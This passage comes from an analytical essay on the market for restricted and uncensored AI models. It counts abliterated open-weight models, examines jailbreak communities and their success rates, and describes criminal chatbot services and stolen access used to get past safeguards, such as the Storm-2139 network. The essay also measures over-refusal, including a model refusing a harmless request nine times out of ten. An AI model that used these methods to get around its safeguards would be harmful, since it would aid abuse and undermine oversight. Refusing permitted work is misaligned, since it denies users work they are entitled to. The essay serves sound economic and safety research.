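Whether the condition holds depends on the company, so permissive and restricted sellers can coexist. A small company that sells only to consumers has no revenue from business customers to lose. It may also gain far more than 8% from being permissive, because that may be the main reason customers know about it.

Legal risk can deter small companies too. If a company with $5 million in consumer revenue would gain 8% by dropping a restriction, an expected legal cost of $1 million would exceed the $400,000 gain. The smallest sellers can be permissive mainly when they are hard to sue or have little to lose, so legal pressure could shrink this part of the market considerably.

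Each new permissive seller also makes permissiveness less profitable for the next, because more companies share the same customers and g falls. In the table, the company with $100 million in business revenue would gain by dropping the restriction when g is 8%. If several small permissive companies entered first and reduced g to 3%, it would gain $3 million from consumers but lose $4 million from businesses, so it would do better to keep the restriction. Small sellers with no business customers could keep entering until almost no profit was left.

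Companies can also apply the condition to each restriction separately. If a chatbot refuses harmless questions about medicines, both consumers and businesses will probably welcome a fix, so l is negative and the company should remove the restriction. Few customers want bomb instructions, and the legal cost of supplying them could be enormous. Sexual content for adults is a less clear case, and companies have made different choices. OpenAI shelved a planned adult mode, while the makers of Grok advertised looser rules.

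### Evidence that would separate the two views

If restrictions survive for these reasons, use of permissive models should grow until most people who care strongly about refusals have switched, then level off. Those models should be cheap, because many small sellers can offer similar ones. Large companies would probably continue to adjust their restrictions, sometimes loosening them substantially, but keep those their business customers or lawyers care about.

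Continued growth in the use of permissive models well beyond the keenest users would refute this view. It would also be refuted if a large AI company that earns most of its revenue from businesses dropped restrictions its clients said they valued and still kept those clients. That would show that l, on which the argument depends, is close to zero. It would be just as damaging if ordinary businesses chose permissive models for jobs such as customer service, because the view depends on those businesses wanting restrictions.

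Low prices alone wouldn't settle much, because the view that competition removes restrictions allows for them too.

A restriction that survives only because the law requires it is also poor evidence that customers want it. Restrictions that go further than the law requires are more informative, especially at companies with permissive rivals. If those companies keep them for years without losing market share, customers, staff or investors are probably making them worth keeping.

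## How many people use uncensored open-weight models

Nobody knows how many people use uncensored models, because the models mostly run on users' own computers. Researchers therefore rely on public counts of the altered models, their downloads, and the software built on them.

According to WYSU's report, Hugging Face had over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The number of people using them may not have grown as much, and that number is what companies selling restricted models have to worry about.

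### Three censuses

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 repositories of uncensored models that were online by 9 September 2025. They came from 1,303 accounts, and each usually held one model. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, excluding 837 repositories with missing figures. By comparison, Alibaba's unaltered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million.

The paper's 80% compliance rate for altered models came from testing 20 of them, not chosen at random, on 50 unsafe requests. A script looked for models that appeared to have had their refusals removed, then picked mostly large and recent ones from each family. So the test confirms that removing refusals works, but it doesn't show how many of the 8,608 repositories hold a model altered this way.

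The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, tried to separate original uncensored models from copies. It searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false positives. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which other people had compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers. No human checked the sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

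*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) relied less on model names. Many model pages give few details but do name the parent model or the training data. The researchers mapped these relationships among 17,104 models, labelled some of the models and datasets as censored or uncensored, and trained a neural network to infer the rest. For example, a model is probably uncensored if its parent is uncensored and somebody trained it further on toxic text. As of July 2025, this method had classified 11,598 models as uncensored. The 84 that the team tested answered 69% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23% for a group of restricted models.

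| Census | Data up to | Repositories | Repackaged copies among them | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | at least half | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 8,164 | no total |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | about 179 million |

The number of distinct uncensored models is therefore much smaller than the headline figures, probably a few thousand. 10a Labs' total also includes 178 datasets and 547 models made by merging other models.

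### Why the download totals disagree

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model across 11,598 models, which comes to about 179 million downloads. That is four times the total in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which used data collected two months earlier.

Much of the gap comes from a few models. The ten most downloaded account for about 85 million downloads, or 47% of the total. Seven of those ten, with 73 million downloads, are unaltered original releases: three versions of Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and four older GPT-Neo and GPT-J models. The older four date from 2021, before developers routinely trained models to refuse anything. Because Lin and colleagues were studying cybercrime, they had reason to include any model without working safeguards. But someone who downloaded Mistral 7B may simply have wanted a good free model that fitted on a laptop,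 so those downloads are poor evidence of demand for fewer refusals.

Without the seven, about 107 million downloads remain, still two and a half times the lower total. The inference from family connections probably explains some of the difference, because it can pick up models that are not advertised as uncensored.

The lower total, 8,608, may include models that nobody has uncensored. The search terms in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay", which finds models trained to play fictional characters whether or not anyone has modified them to refuse less. If 30% of the results were false positives, as in the 10a Labs search, the total would fall to about 6,000. The two searches used different terms, so this is only a rough guide to the possible error.

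A few popular models dominate every count. Fewer than 8% of the models that Lin and colleagues found had more than 10,000 downloads. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 accounts out of 1,303 received 86% of all downloads. Including or excluding a few accounts can therefore change the total by millions of downloads.

It is also unclear whether people mostly download originals or compressed copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that compressed models made up nearly half of the repositories it studied but only 10% of downloads. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that a single account, mradermacher, had 21% of downloads, because 10a Labs lists that account as the biggest publisher of compressed copies. The paper inferred compression from names and tags, so it may have missed many copies.

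### From downloads to people

Even accurate download counts would be a poor measure of how many people use these models. Hugging Face counts downloads by repository and doesn't publish the number of distinct users. One person may download the same model every day onto a newly rented cloud computer, or try three compressed versions before keeping one.

Software also downloads models without anyone wanting to use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's complete download history, gives the example of OPT-125M, a small model that a popular program for running models downloads automatically whenever its developers test their code. The study used better data than the public has, counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. Automatic downloads still inflated the figures for old models so much that its main analysis excluded any download of a model more than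 a year old.

Automated downloads may also inflate the counts for uncensored models. On one Hugging Face listing, an abliterated version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters had 208,000 downloads but only 51 likes. Two much smaller uncensored models on the same list each had fewer than 5,000 downloads but more than 140 likes. A model with 72 billion parameters is too big for most home computers, so the 208,000 downloads are more likely to come from a few automated systems loading it repeatedly than from that many individual users.

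Download counts can also understate the number of users. One download can serve thousands of people if a company hosts the model, and friends can share the file. People also get models from other sites, including copies of models that Hugging Face has removed.

The number of downloads per person is unknown. The 43.1 million downloads would represent about 8.6 million people at five downloads each, 2.2 million at 20 each, or 430,000 at 100 each. All three figures cover everyone who had ever downloaded one of these models by September 2025, including people who tried one briefly and deleted it.

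*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads of all kinds of models between June 2020 and August 2025, so the 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models would be very roughly 2% of the total. The 43.1 million comes from public figures, which include more repeat downloads than the paper's data, and this inflates the share. But the 2.2 billion includes models for images, speech and search, so the share among chat models could be well above 2%.

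These totals are also cumulative, so they say nothing about whether uncensored models' share of use is rising.

### One model and its altered copy

Comparing an abliterated model with its original is a more direct test. If most people disliked refusals enough to switch models, the abliterated copy should at least rival the original in use.

Uncensored versions of Qwen2.5 appear to be downloaded far less than the original. In the library of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models, an abliterated version had 54,700 downloads across all its sizes. The original had 38.4 million on Hugging Face in its 7-billion-parameter size alone, about 700 times as many. Comparing different sites favors the original, but the pattern is similar within Hugging Face, where an uncensored version of the same 7-billion-parameter model showed 1,820 downloads. The site's listings show recent monthly figures,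 and two years at that rate would come to fewer than 44,000.

These ratios exaggerate the original's lead among people who chat with models. Companies build the original into products and researchers use it as a standard model for experiments, so software downloads it repeatedly. Demand for uncensored versions is also spread across many competing copies. The true ratio is probably much lower than 700 to one, but that figure would have to be several hundred times too high for the uncensored versions to be equally popular.

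Some altered models have many more downloads. The *huihui_ai* account page on Ollama lists an abliterated version of DeepSeek's R1 with 672,800 downloads and one of Qwen3 with 175,300. An uncensored version of Google's small Gemma 4 model had 437,000 downloads on Hugging Face.

Not everyone who downloads an uncensored model wants to remove safety restrictions. The search company Perplexity made R1 1776 to remove Chinese political censorship from DeepSeek's R1, and it has the second-most likes of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified. A user who wants an uncensored answer about Tiananmen Square may not mind a model refusing to help with a bomb.

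### What the altered copy costs its user

Damage from the edit could be one reason people stay with the original models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6% of the altered models' replies were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, and another 0.6% were errors. The unaltered models produced neither. One failed reply in 30 is tolerable in a chatbot used for fun, but it would be a bigger problem in a program that has to complete a hundred steps without supervision.

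Test scores suggest that the loss depends on who did the editing. In Young's arithmetic tests, for example, two of the tools did almost no damage. The 2024 paper that traced refusals to a single direction reported little change on most tests of ability, but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that have a popular but wrong answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Perhaps suppressing refusals also makes a model more likely to agree with mistaken beliefs, though nobody has established why the scores fall.

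So a careful edit does fairly little damage to the model, and that damage is unlikely to explain most of the gap in downloads. More likely, most users don't run into refusals often enough to look for another version, or don't know one exists.

Someone who switches from the best restricted models to an uncensored model run at home usually gives up much more than a year's progress. The most common model size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was about 8 billion parameters, which suits a mid-range graphics card. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates a lag of less than a year, but only for the best open-weight models, which are far larger.

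People can avoid this loss by using both kinds of model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites researchers who showed that someone could develop ransomware by drafting basic malware with an uncensored model and improving it with a more capable restricted one. Of the 52 commercial websites that Lin and colleagues found running on uncensored models, 71% also offered restricted or closed ones. So someone who uses an uncensored model may still be a customer of a company that sells restricted ones.

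### What Heretic changed

Heretic, released in November 2025, reduced abliteration to a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month afterwards.

Heretic accounts for most of this increase, but probably not all of it. It produced 132 of the originals published in November, or 55.5%, and 54% of those published in early 2026. If Heretic produced about 54% of the 338, other methods produced some 155 a month, well above the earlier average of 89. Production may already have been rising before the release, in which case comparing averages overstates Heretic's effect. Alternatively, some Heretic users may not have said which tool they used, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of the method.

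The number of accounts publishing uncensored models also rose, from about 640 to at least 1,055. Heretic's users published 4.6 models each on average, and one account covered 72 model families in 79 days. At that pace, a person is altering new releases as they appear, whether or not anyone has asked for them. When altering a model takes minutes, the number of altered models mostly reflects how easy they are to make.

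Repackaging is a somewhat better sign of demand because part of it responds to requests. The mradermacher account lets people ask for a compressed copy of a particular model, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. About 80% of what the account publishes is uncensored. That shows steady interest over two years from a community that may number in the thousands.

### Applications grew before the models did

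On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic was released, so a shortage of uncensored models hadn't been holding programmers back. 10a Labs points to Ollama, which was becoming easier to build on at about that time. Of the applications' instruction pages, 43% mention Ollama and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Hartford's Dolphin models are used in 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama's standard library includes them.

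Installation has kept getting easier. An abliterated Qwen3.5 on Ollama has 135,700 downloads, and its page lists one-line commands for running the model inside coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex.

The timing fits the idea that convenience limits demand, but it doesn't prove it. Programmers were writing more AI software of every kind in 2025, and without a count of similar applications built on restricted models, it is impossible to tell whether the uncensored ones were gaining share. About 16% of the applications process documents, which models rarely refuse to do, so their programmers may not have cared about refusals and may have picked Dolphin because it was easy to install.

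Most of these projects also have tiny audiences. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or an average of seven each. The applications for sexual roleplay and storytelling averaged fewer than four.

If convenience matters this much, many users do prefer fewer refusals, but only weakly. They will use an uncensored model if they can get it running with one command, but not if setup takes an afternoon. Sellers of restricted models have benefited from this inconvenience, which is now disappearing.

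### Few uncensored models on the largest shared service

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted only one uncensored model on OpenRouter in October 2025, even though convenience should matter less on a hosting service, where users don't have to install anything.

The number of uncensored models on OpenRouter depends on how "uncensored" is defined. One model available there, the creative-writing model Cydonia 24B, is described as uncensored by TypingMind, which makes a chat program. Several other models for fiction might qualify under a loose definition. Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* (2026) put the catalogue at more than 500 models in August 2026, so even ten uncensored models would be less than 2% of it. No recent published count is available to replace the figure of one.

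Other hosts offer far more uncensored models. Featherless listed 781 under its "uncensored" filter in 2026, and companies such as Venice.ai sell access to uncensored models directly. Neither catalogue shows how much people use the models, because a host that loads a model only when a customer requests it can list hundreds that almost nobody uses.

### Roleplay moves to open-weight models

The best evidence on use, as opposed to supply, comes from OpenRouter's records. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the service. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and customers usually pay by the token.

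By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on the service. Roleplay made up about 52% of those tokens, or roughly 17% of the service's total. This category includes interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, as well as adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models do well in roleplay partly because content filters constrain them less.

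In May 2025, closed models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens. By late 2025 they handled 42%, while Western open-weight models handled 43% and Chinese ones about 15%. The ratio of closed to open-weight use fell from 2.3 to 0.7 in about two quarters. In the formula for relative share, that gives an s of about 0.44 a quarter, more than twice the faster of the two rates in the earlier table.

But this is a shift from closed models to open-weight ones, and most open-weight models still refuse some requests. OpenRouter's catalogue has so few uncensored models that most of the roleplay traffic probably went to unmodified models. Roleplay users may have wanted a model that would write a fight scene or a romance without refusing, rather than one that would write anything.

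Adult content also appears to be a minority of roleplay. About 15.4% of roleplay tokens carried an "adult" label, while nearly 60% fell under roleplaying games. If the proportion was the same among open-weight models, adult roleplay made up about 8% of their traffic and less than 3% of all traffic on the service. The true figure could well be higher, because an automatic classifier assigned the labels from the first 1,000 characters of a request and could miss adult content that came later. The labels also cover only about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

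### Permissiveness or price

Price could explain the same shift. Long roleplays use many tokens because the model reprocesses the story so far for each reply, and hobbyists pay for these tokens themselves. In the OpenRouter data, customers paid about $0.39 per million tokens for DeepSeek V3 and $1.94 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Roleplay as a whole cost less than the market median of $0.73.

Price can't be the only reason, though, because some closed models were cheaper. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about $0.15 per million tokens, less than half the price of DeepSeek V3, so roleplayers who cared only about price could have used Gemini. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. This comparison is weak evidence about how customers respond to prices, because more expensive models tend to be better, which attracts customers despite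 the price.

Two Chinese families of open-weight models provide some evidence that permissiveness attracts people who want roleplay. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter, while Qwen's models, which are also cheap, were mostly used for programming. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that unaltered Qwen models were among the strictest it tested, while a small DeepSeek model complied with 39% of unsafe requests, at least twice as many as any other unaltered model. But two families are far too few to show that permissiveness caused the difference in use, and the DeepSeek model tested was much smaller than the ones people used on OpenRouter. People may also have chosen DeepSeek's models for roleplay because they write better dialogue.

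The data can't separate these explanations any further, because Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to what people wrote or what the models replied. A better test would follow individual customers and check whether they switched soon after a refusal. Price, writing quality and permissiveness probably all contributed to the fall from 70% to 42%, so it shouldn't be attributed entirely to a dislike of restrictions.

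It is also unclear whether roleplayers stay with a model after switching to it. The customers most likely to stay with a model were using closed ones. About 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude Sonnet 4 in May were still active five months later. No group of DeepSeek users was as stable, although some left and came back. This suggests that DeepSeek's customers switch often, but those who left didn't necessarily return to a stricter model. Many may have gone to another open-weight one.

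OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they are mostly developers and enthusiasts who like to choose between models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter's figures as a measure of the popularity of open-weight models, because the selection and user base are limited and the figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT through its own app and people who run uncensored models at home.

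### Programming grows faster

While roleplay was moving to open-weight models, programming grew from about 11% of all tokens on the service in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. Closed models handled most of the programming work, and Anthropic received over 60% of spending on it for most of the period.

Token counts overstate the change in how people use models. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of existing code, compared with an average of about 6,000 for all requests, so programmers' share of customers is smaller than their share of tokens. But sellers charge by the token, so the extra tokens still bring in revenue. In 2025, companies selling restricted models lost market share in roleplay, where prices are low, but kept most of the business in programming, the fastest-growing category.

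## Jailbreaking, criminal services and stolen access as signs of demand

Downloading an uncensored model takes little effort, but some people go to much more trouble to avoid restrictions. They work to get past a restricted model's rules, pay criminals for a chatbot, or risk prosecution by using stolen accounts. The effort, money and risk they accept give some idea of how strong the demand is. Their choice of model also matters, because someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT has chosen a restricted product despite wanting fewer restrictions.

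### A few people write jailbreaks and many copy them

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts. Of those accounts, 79% shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

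Most users of jailbreaks don't write them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) studied a large set of real conversations and found that many of the jailbreaks in it were exact copies of ones circulating online. These users only have to find a prompt, paste it in, and look for another when it stops working. Prompts could stop working quickly. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time.

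The main Reddit forum for sharing jailbreaks, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had 13,500 members in the same study, or about one for every 170 in the general ChatGPT forum. When Reddit banned it in December 2025, it had over 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Membership grew 17-fold in about two years, but ChatGPT also gained many users over the same period. Membership also accumulates, since people who join out of curiosity rarely leave.

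The ban removed the jailbreaking community that was easiest to count. Even before the ban, its size was an incomplete measure of demand because jailbreakers had begun to use other sites. Most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found from before September 2023 were on Reddit and Discord, but from that month more than 75% of the new ones were on prompt-sharing websites.

### What people ask for when nobody knows who they are

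Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. In the year to May 2024 they gathered about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Two automatic classifiers checked each message for toxic content, a category that includes sexual material, insults and threats. At least one flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. OpenAI's classifier labelled 88.5% of the toxic messages as sexual.

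The service required no account, and people had shared its link on Reddit, so it probably attracted more of these requests than ChatGPT's own app. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6% of users' messages there, 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, where people chose which of their conversations to make public. None of the three is a fair sample of ordinary users. AI companies have better data, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) points out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content.

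Gupta and colleagues used a language model to sort the 573,453 English conversations in the same logs. About 10% were sexually explicit, and nine in ten of those were also requests for fiction. Fiction overall made up 34%, but 2% of the people who asked for it, or around 200 people, accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some asked for versions of the same story for months. When the researchers counted only one conversation per person, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. They didn't publish the same correction for explicit content, but its share would probably fall sharply too, since most of it was fiction.

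How much such heavy users matter to competition depends on how they pay. A company that charges by the token would want to keep them, but one that charges a flat subscription may lose money on each of them and have little reason to stop them from leaving for a permissive rival.

The seven most prominent jailbreaks appear 9,845 times in the logs and came from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of all addresses. Other people must have used less common jailbreaks. Three of the seven have names that advertise sexual content, and these three account for about two-thirds of the uses.

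The jailbreak with the most users was the famous "Do Anything Now", which Shen and colleagues named their paper after. It succeeded 16% of the time, and its 531 users tried it about four times each. The most heavily used erotic jailbreak succeeded 62% of the time, and its 211 users tried it about 18 times each. It seems that many people tried "Do Anything Now" because they had heard of it, while a smaller group kept using the erotic jailbreak because it worked. The success rates are rough, however, because Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if a classifier flagged the reply. A rude joke might therefore count, but a forbidden political opinion probably wouldn't.

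### Motives

People who publish uncensored models often describe what the models are for. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 models they had identified and sorted the stated purposes into ten groups. A model can appear in several groups.

| Stated purpose | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult roleplay | 3,446 | 30% |
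| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

These are counts of models, so they reflect what publishers expected people to want. Sex and fiction are much more common than crime in both these counts and the conversation logs.

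Sexual content may matter mostly as part of companionship or romance. *Me and My Bot (2026)*, a study of Reddit forums about AI companions, found that sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each the main subject of about six times as many. Some of these forums prohibit explicit posts, and people may not want to discuss sex with strangers, so the figure doesn't measure how often they have sexual conversations with chatbots. But it suggests that some users want a companion that can occasionally be sexual, which a mostly restricted product could provide.

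Security workers have a different problem, because a person testing a company's defences asks many of the same questions as a person attacking them. Firms such as WhiteRabbitNeo publish uncensored models for this work. Some of their users might return to a developer of restricted models if it verified who they were.

Demand for fewer political restrictions is harder to find. The popularity of R1 1776 shows that some people object to Chinese censorship, and Zhao and colleagues noticed many political prompts in their logs. But the examples they give, such as whether Putin was right to invade Ukraine, are ordinary questions, with no sign that users were trying to get round a rule.

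Curiosity probably explains much of the early jailbreaking. According to PiunikaWeb, jailbreaking in 2022 was mostly about getting ChatGPT to tell a joke it shouldn't. People with this motive are not potential customers for an uncensored model, because they are attracted by breaking rules that such a model doesn't have.

Other requests harm people who have no part in the conversation. The Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) reported WIRED's finding that a Reddit user had posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini. Another user posted the result. WIRED also found that basic prompts were enough to make mainstream chatbots produce such images, so these users had needed little effort to get past the restrictions.

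### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminals began selling their own chatbots in ChatGPT's first year, under names such as WormGPT. A study by Lin and colleagues examined 212 of these services, which it named "Malla", for malicious applications of language models. The services offered to write phishing emails, build fraudulent websites and produce code for attacks. The study identified only eight underlying models, which suggests that most sellers were packaging a model someone else had made.

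A seller in that position has little to protect its price. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for posts naming uncensored models and found 32. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to get the same thing for nothing, and one post offered readers their own "DarkGPT" for free. The search would have missed sellers who don't name their models, so 32 is a minimum.

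New services still appear. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the security company Sophos had found a subscription called Luciferus for sale on a hacking forum. A month earlier, *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) described Kriminal.ai, which markets itself to cybercriminals on the open web, takes cryptocurrency and has five price tiers. The security company ThreatDown found that the service was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's mainstream chatbot.

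The arrival of new sellers three years after WormGPT suggests that they still expect to find buyers. It doesn't show that any one service has lasted, and advertised prices don't show how much was sold. New names would also keep appearing if these businesses were easy to start and quick to fail.

Sexual roleplay may be a larger business than hacking. Of the 52 commercial websites that Lin and colleagues found running on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual roleplay and 10 offered hacking or malicious code. One of the roleplay sites, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. If every user had bought the cheapest subscription, the site would have earned about $280,000 a month. But the researchers found only 183 accounts that mentioned paying, which would bring in less than $3,700 a month at the same price. The site's actual revenue could be almost anywhere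 between those two figures.

Muah.AI's more expensive subscriptions offer stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The cheaper plan already came with uncensored models, so the company evidently thought some customers would pay more for capability.

### Stealing access to a restricted model

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over stolen access to its AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) called the network Storm-2139 and named four of the members it had traced, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By Microsoft's account, some members built tools for getting past safeguards. Others used exposed login credentials to enter customers' accounts, then resold the access, often at several levels of service. Buyers used it largely to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

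The service they broke into included DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from its training data and added filters, and Microsoft had added its own safeguards. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants nevertheless generated thousands of harmful images.

It isn't clear how many customers the network had. After a court let Microsoft seize one of its websites, suspected members began emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One email that Microsoft published described a proxy server that had more than 3,500 users and passed their requests through stolen accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the sender, who was trying to incriminate a rival, had reason to exaggerate it.

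People could already run free image generators without filters, so these users must have wanted more than unfiltered output. They may have wanted DALL·E's better pictures. Price and convenience may also have mattered, because stolen access requires no expensive graphics card and someone else pays for it.

Of the seven alleged end users the complaint describes, four made abusive images. The other three had entered the system unlawfully but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. They seem to have wanted a good model without paying for it, and might have been content with the restrictions. Seven people whom Microsoft happened to trace are too few to generalise from, but their cases suggest that not every stolen account reflects demand for fewer limits.

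The four people who made abusive images could have used a permissive model instead of DALL·E only if it matched DALL·E in quality or ease of use. The same may be true of Kriminal.ai's customers, who were buying a developer's restricted model through an intermediary. In both cases the sellers depended on the restricted product, so they could hardly replace it.

### Whether jailbreakers would move to a rival

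Jailbreaking could be a sign of unmet demand that will go to permissive sellers once their models are good enough. But some jailbreakers may prefer the restricted product and want only an occasional exception.

Let q be the share of a person's requests that the restricted model refuses. Let j be the share of those refusals that a jailbreak gets past, and k the value of the permissive model's answers compared with the restricted model's. If the two cost the same and the person will use only one, the restricted model is the better choice when

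q < (1 − k) ÷ (1 − j).

The table shows the highest share of requests a model could refuse before a person would leave. The last column assumes a jailbreak that works 60% of the time, roughly the success rate of jailbreaks for erotic content in the WildChat logs.

| Value of permissive answers | No jailbreak | Jailbreak works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 25% |
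| 95% | 5% | 12.5% |

In every case, someone who wants a forbidden answer once a month stays with the restricted model, while someone who writes erotica all day leaves unless a jailbreak works much more reliably than in this calculation. Counting the effort of jailbreaking would lower the figures in the last column. The calculation also excludes people who use both kinds of model.

Working jailbreaks help restricted sellers keep customers, so blocking them may drive away some heavy users who would otherwise have stayed. Toxic replies in the WildChat logs fell sharply in June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update. This change could have tested the effect, but the logs cover only one service and don't record where users went if they left it.

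The table also suggests that jailbreakers will become more likely to leave restricted models as permissive ones improve. The WildChat logs end in May 2024, and people who jailbroke ChatGPT then may have done so because the alternatives wrote badly. Permissive models will probably write good enough erotic fiction before they write good enough malware, because a clumsy story can still entertain but code that fails is useless. If so, heavy users of fiction should be the first to switch, which fits how roleplay moved to open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025. Criminals who need the most capable model have more reason to keep jailbreaking restricted ones or stealing access to them.

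## What refusals cost mainstream providers and how they respond

Few people look for a jailbreak when a chatbot refuses them. Most rephrase the request, give up or try another product, and the provider may not know which. A provider could find out by answering a random half of the requests it normally refuses, but that would mean answering harmful requests on purpose. A company that rents a model can't adjust the model's refusals.

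### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), used old conversation logs as a substitute for the experiment. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil it in another. For example, a version of GPT-4 received exactly the same prompt ten times, for a TV episode in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. It refused nine times and wrote the episode once. If people are less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal than after an answer to the same request, the refusal is probably the reason.

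Exact repeats are too rare to give a reliable estimate on their own. Kireyev therefore also compared similar prompts, using a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning and a score for how risky it was. Let T be 1 if the model refused the first request. Let Y(1) be whether the user would send another message after a refusal, and Y(0) whether the same user would send one after an answer. The cost of refusing is then

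τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

the average change in the chance of continuing, among the conversations in which the model did refuse. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so the similar conversations have to stand in for the other.

Kireyev applied this to 15 models in the WildChat logs and LMSYS-Chat-1M, counting only prompts with some sign of risk. Some models appeared in two samples, so there were 19 estimates, 13 of them reasonably precise. Seven of those 13 showed a significant loss and six showed no clear effect. The table includes examples of both.

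| Model and sample | Change in chance of continuing (percentage points) | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, extra sample of risky prompts | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini, general traffic | −1.0 | No |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, extra sample of risky prompts | +8.2 | No |

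The two GPT-4o figures come from the same version of the model on the same website, so how much refusals hurt a provider depends partly on who is asking.

A provider that compared refused conversations with answered ones could badly overestimate how much refusals discourage users from continuing, because people who make risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the reply. For Koala-13b, an early open-weight model, the raw gap in continuation was 21 points, but the adjusted gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

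The method depends on the summary and the risk score capturing everything about a prompt that affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. It also works badly on the strictest models. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few answers to compare, so the 13 estimates may omit some of the refusals that hurt providers most.

### From a lost message to a lost customer

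Sending another message is a poor measure of staying with a product. WildChat's users had no subscription to cancel, and those who stopped after a refusal may have come back the next day. Users who continued may have been annoyed and trying again, which seems to explain the odd result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 78% of the messages people typed after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

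These logs don't record the rate at which people move to less restricted models, which is needed for the share-growth formula used earlier. The models are also old now, and both websites attracted enthusiasts and testers. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini, one of the newest models in the set, is the most precise and is close to zero. That is encouraging for sellers of restricted models, but the estimate covers only one small model.

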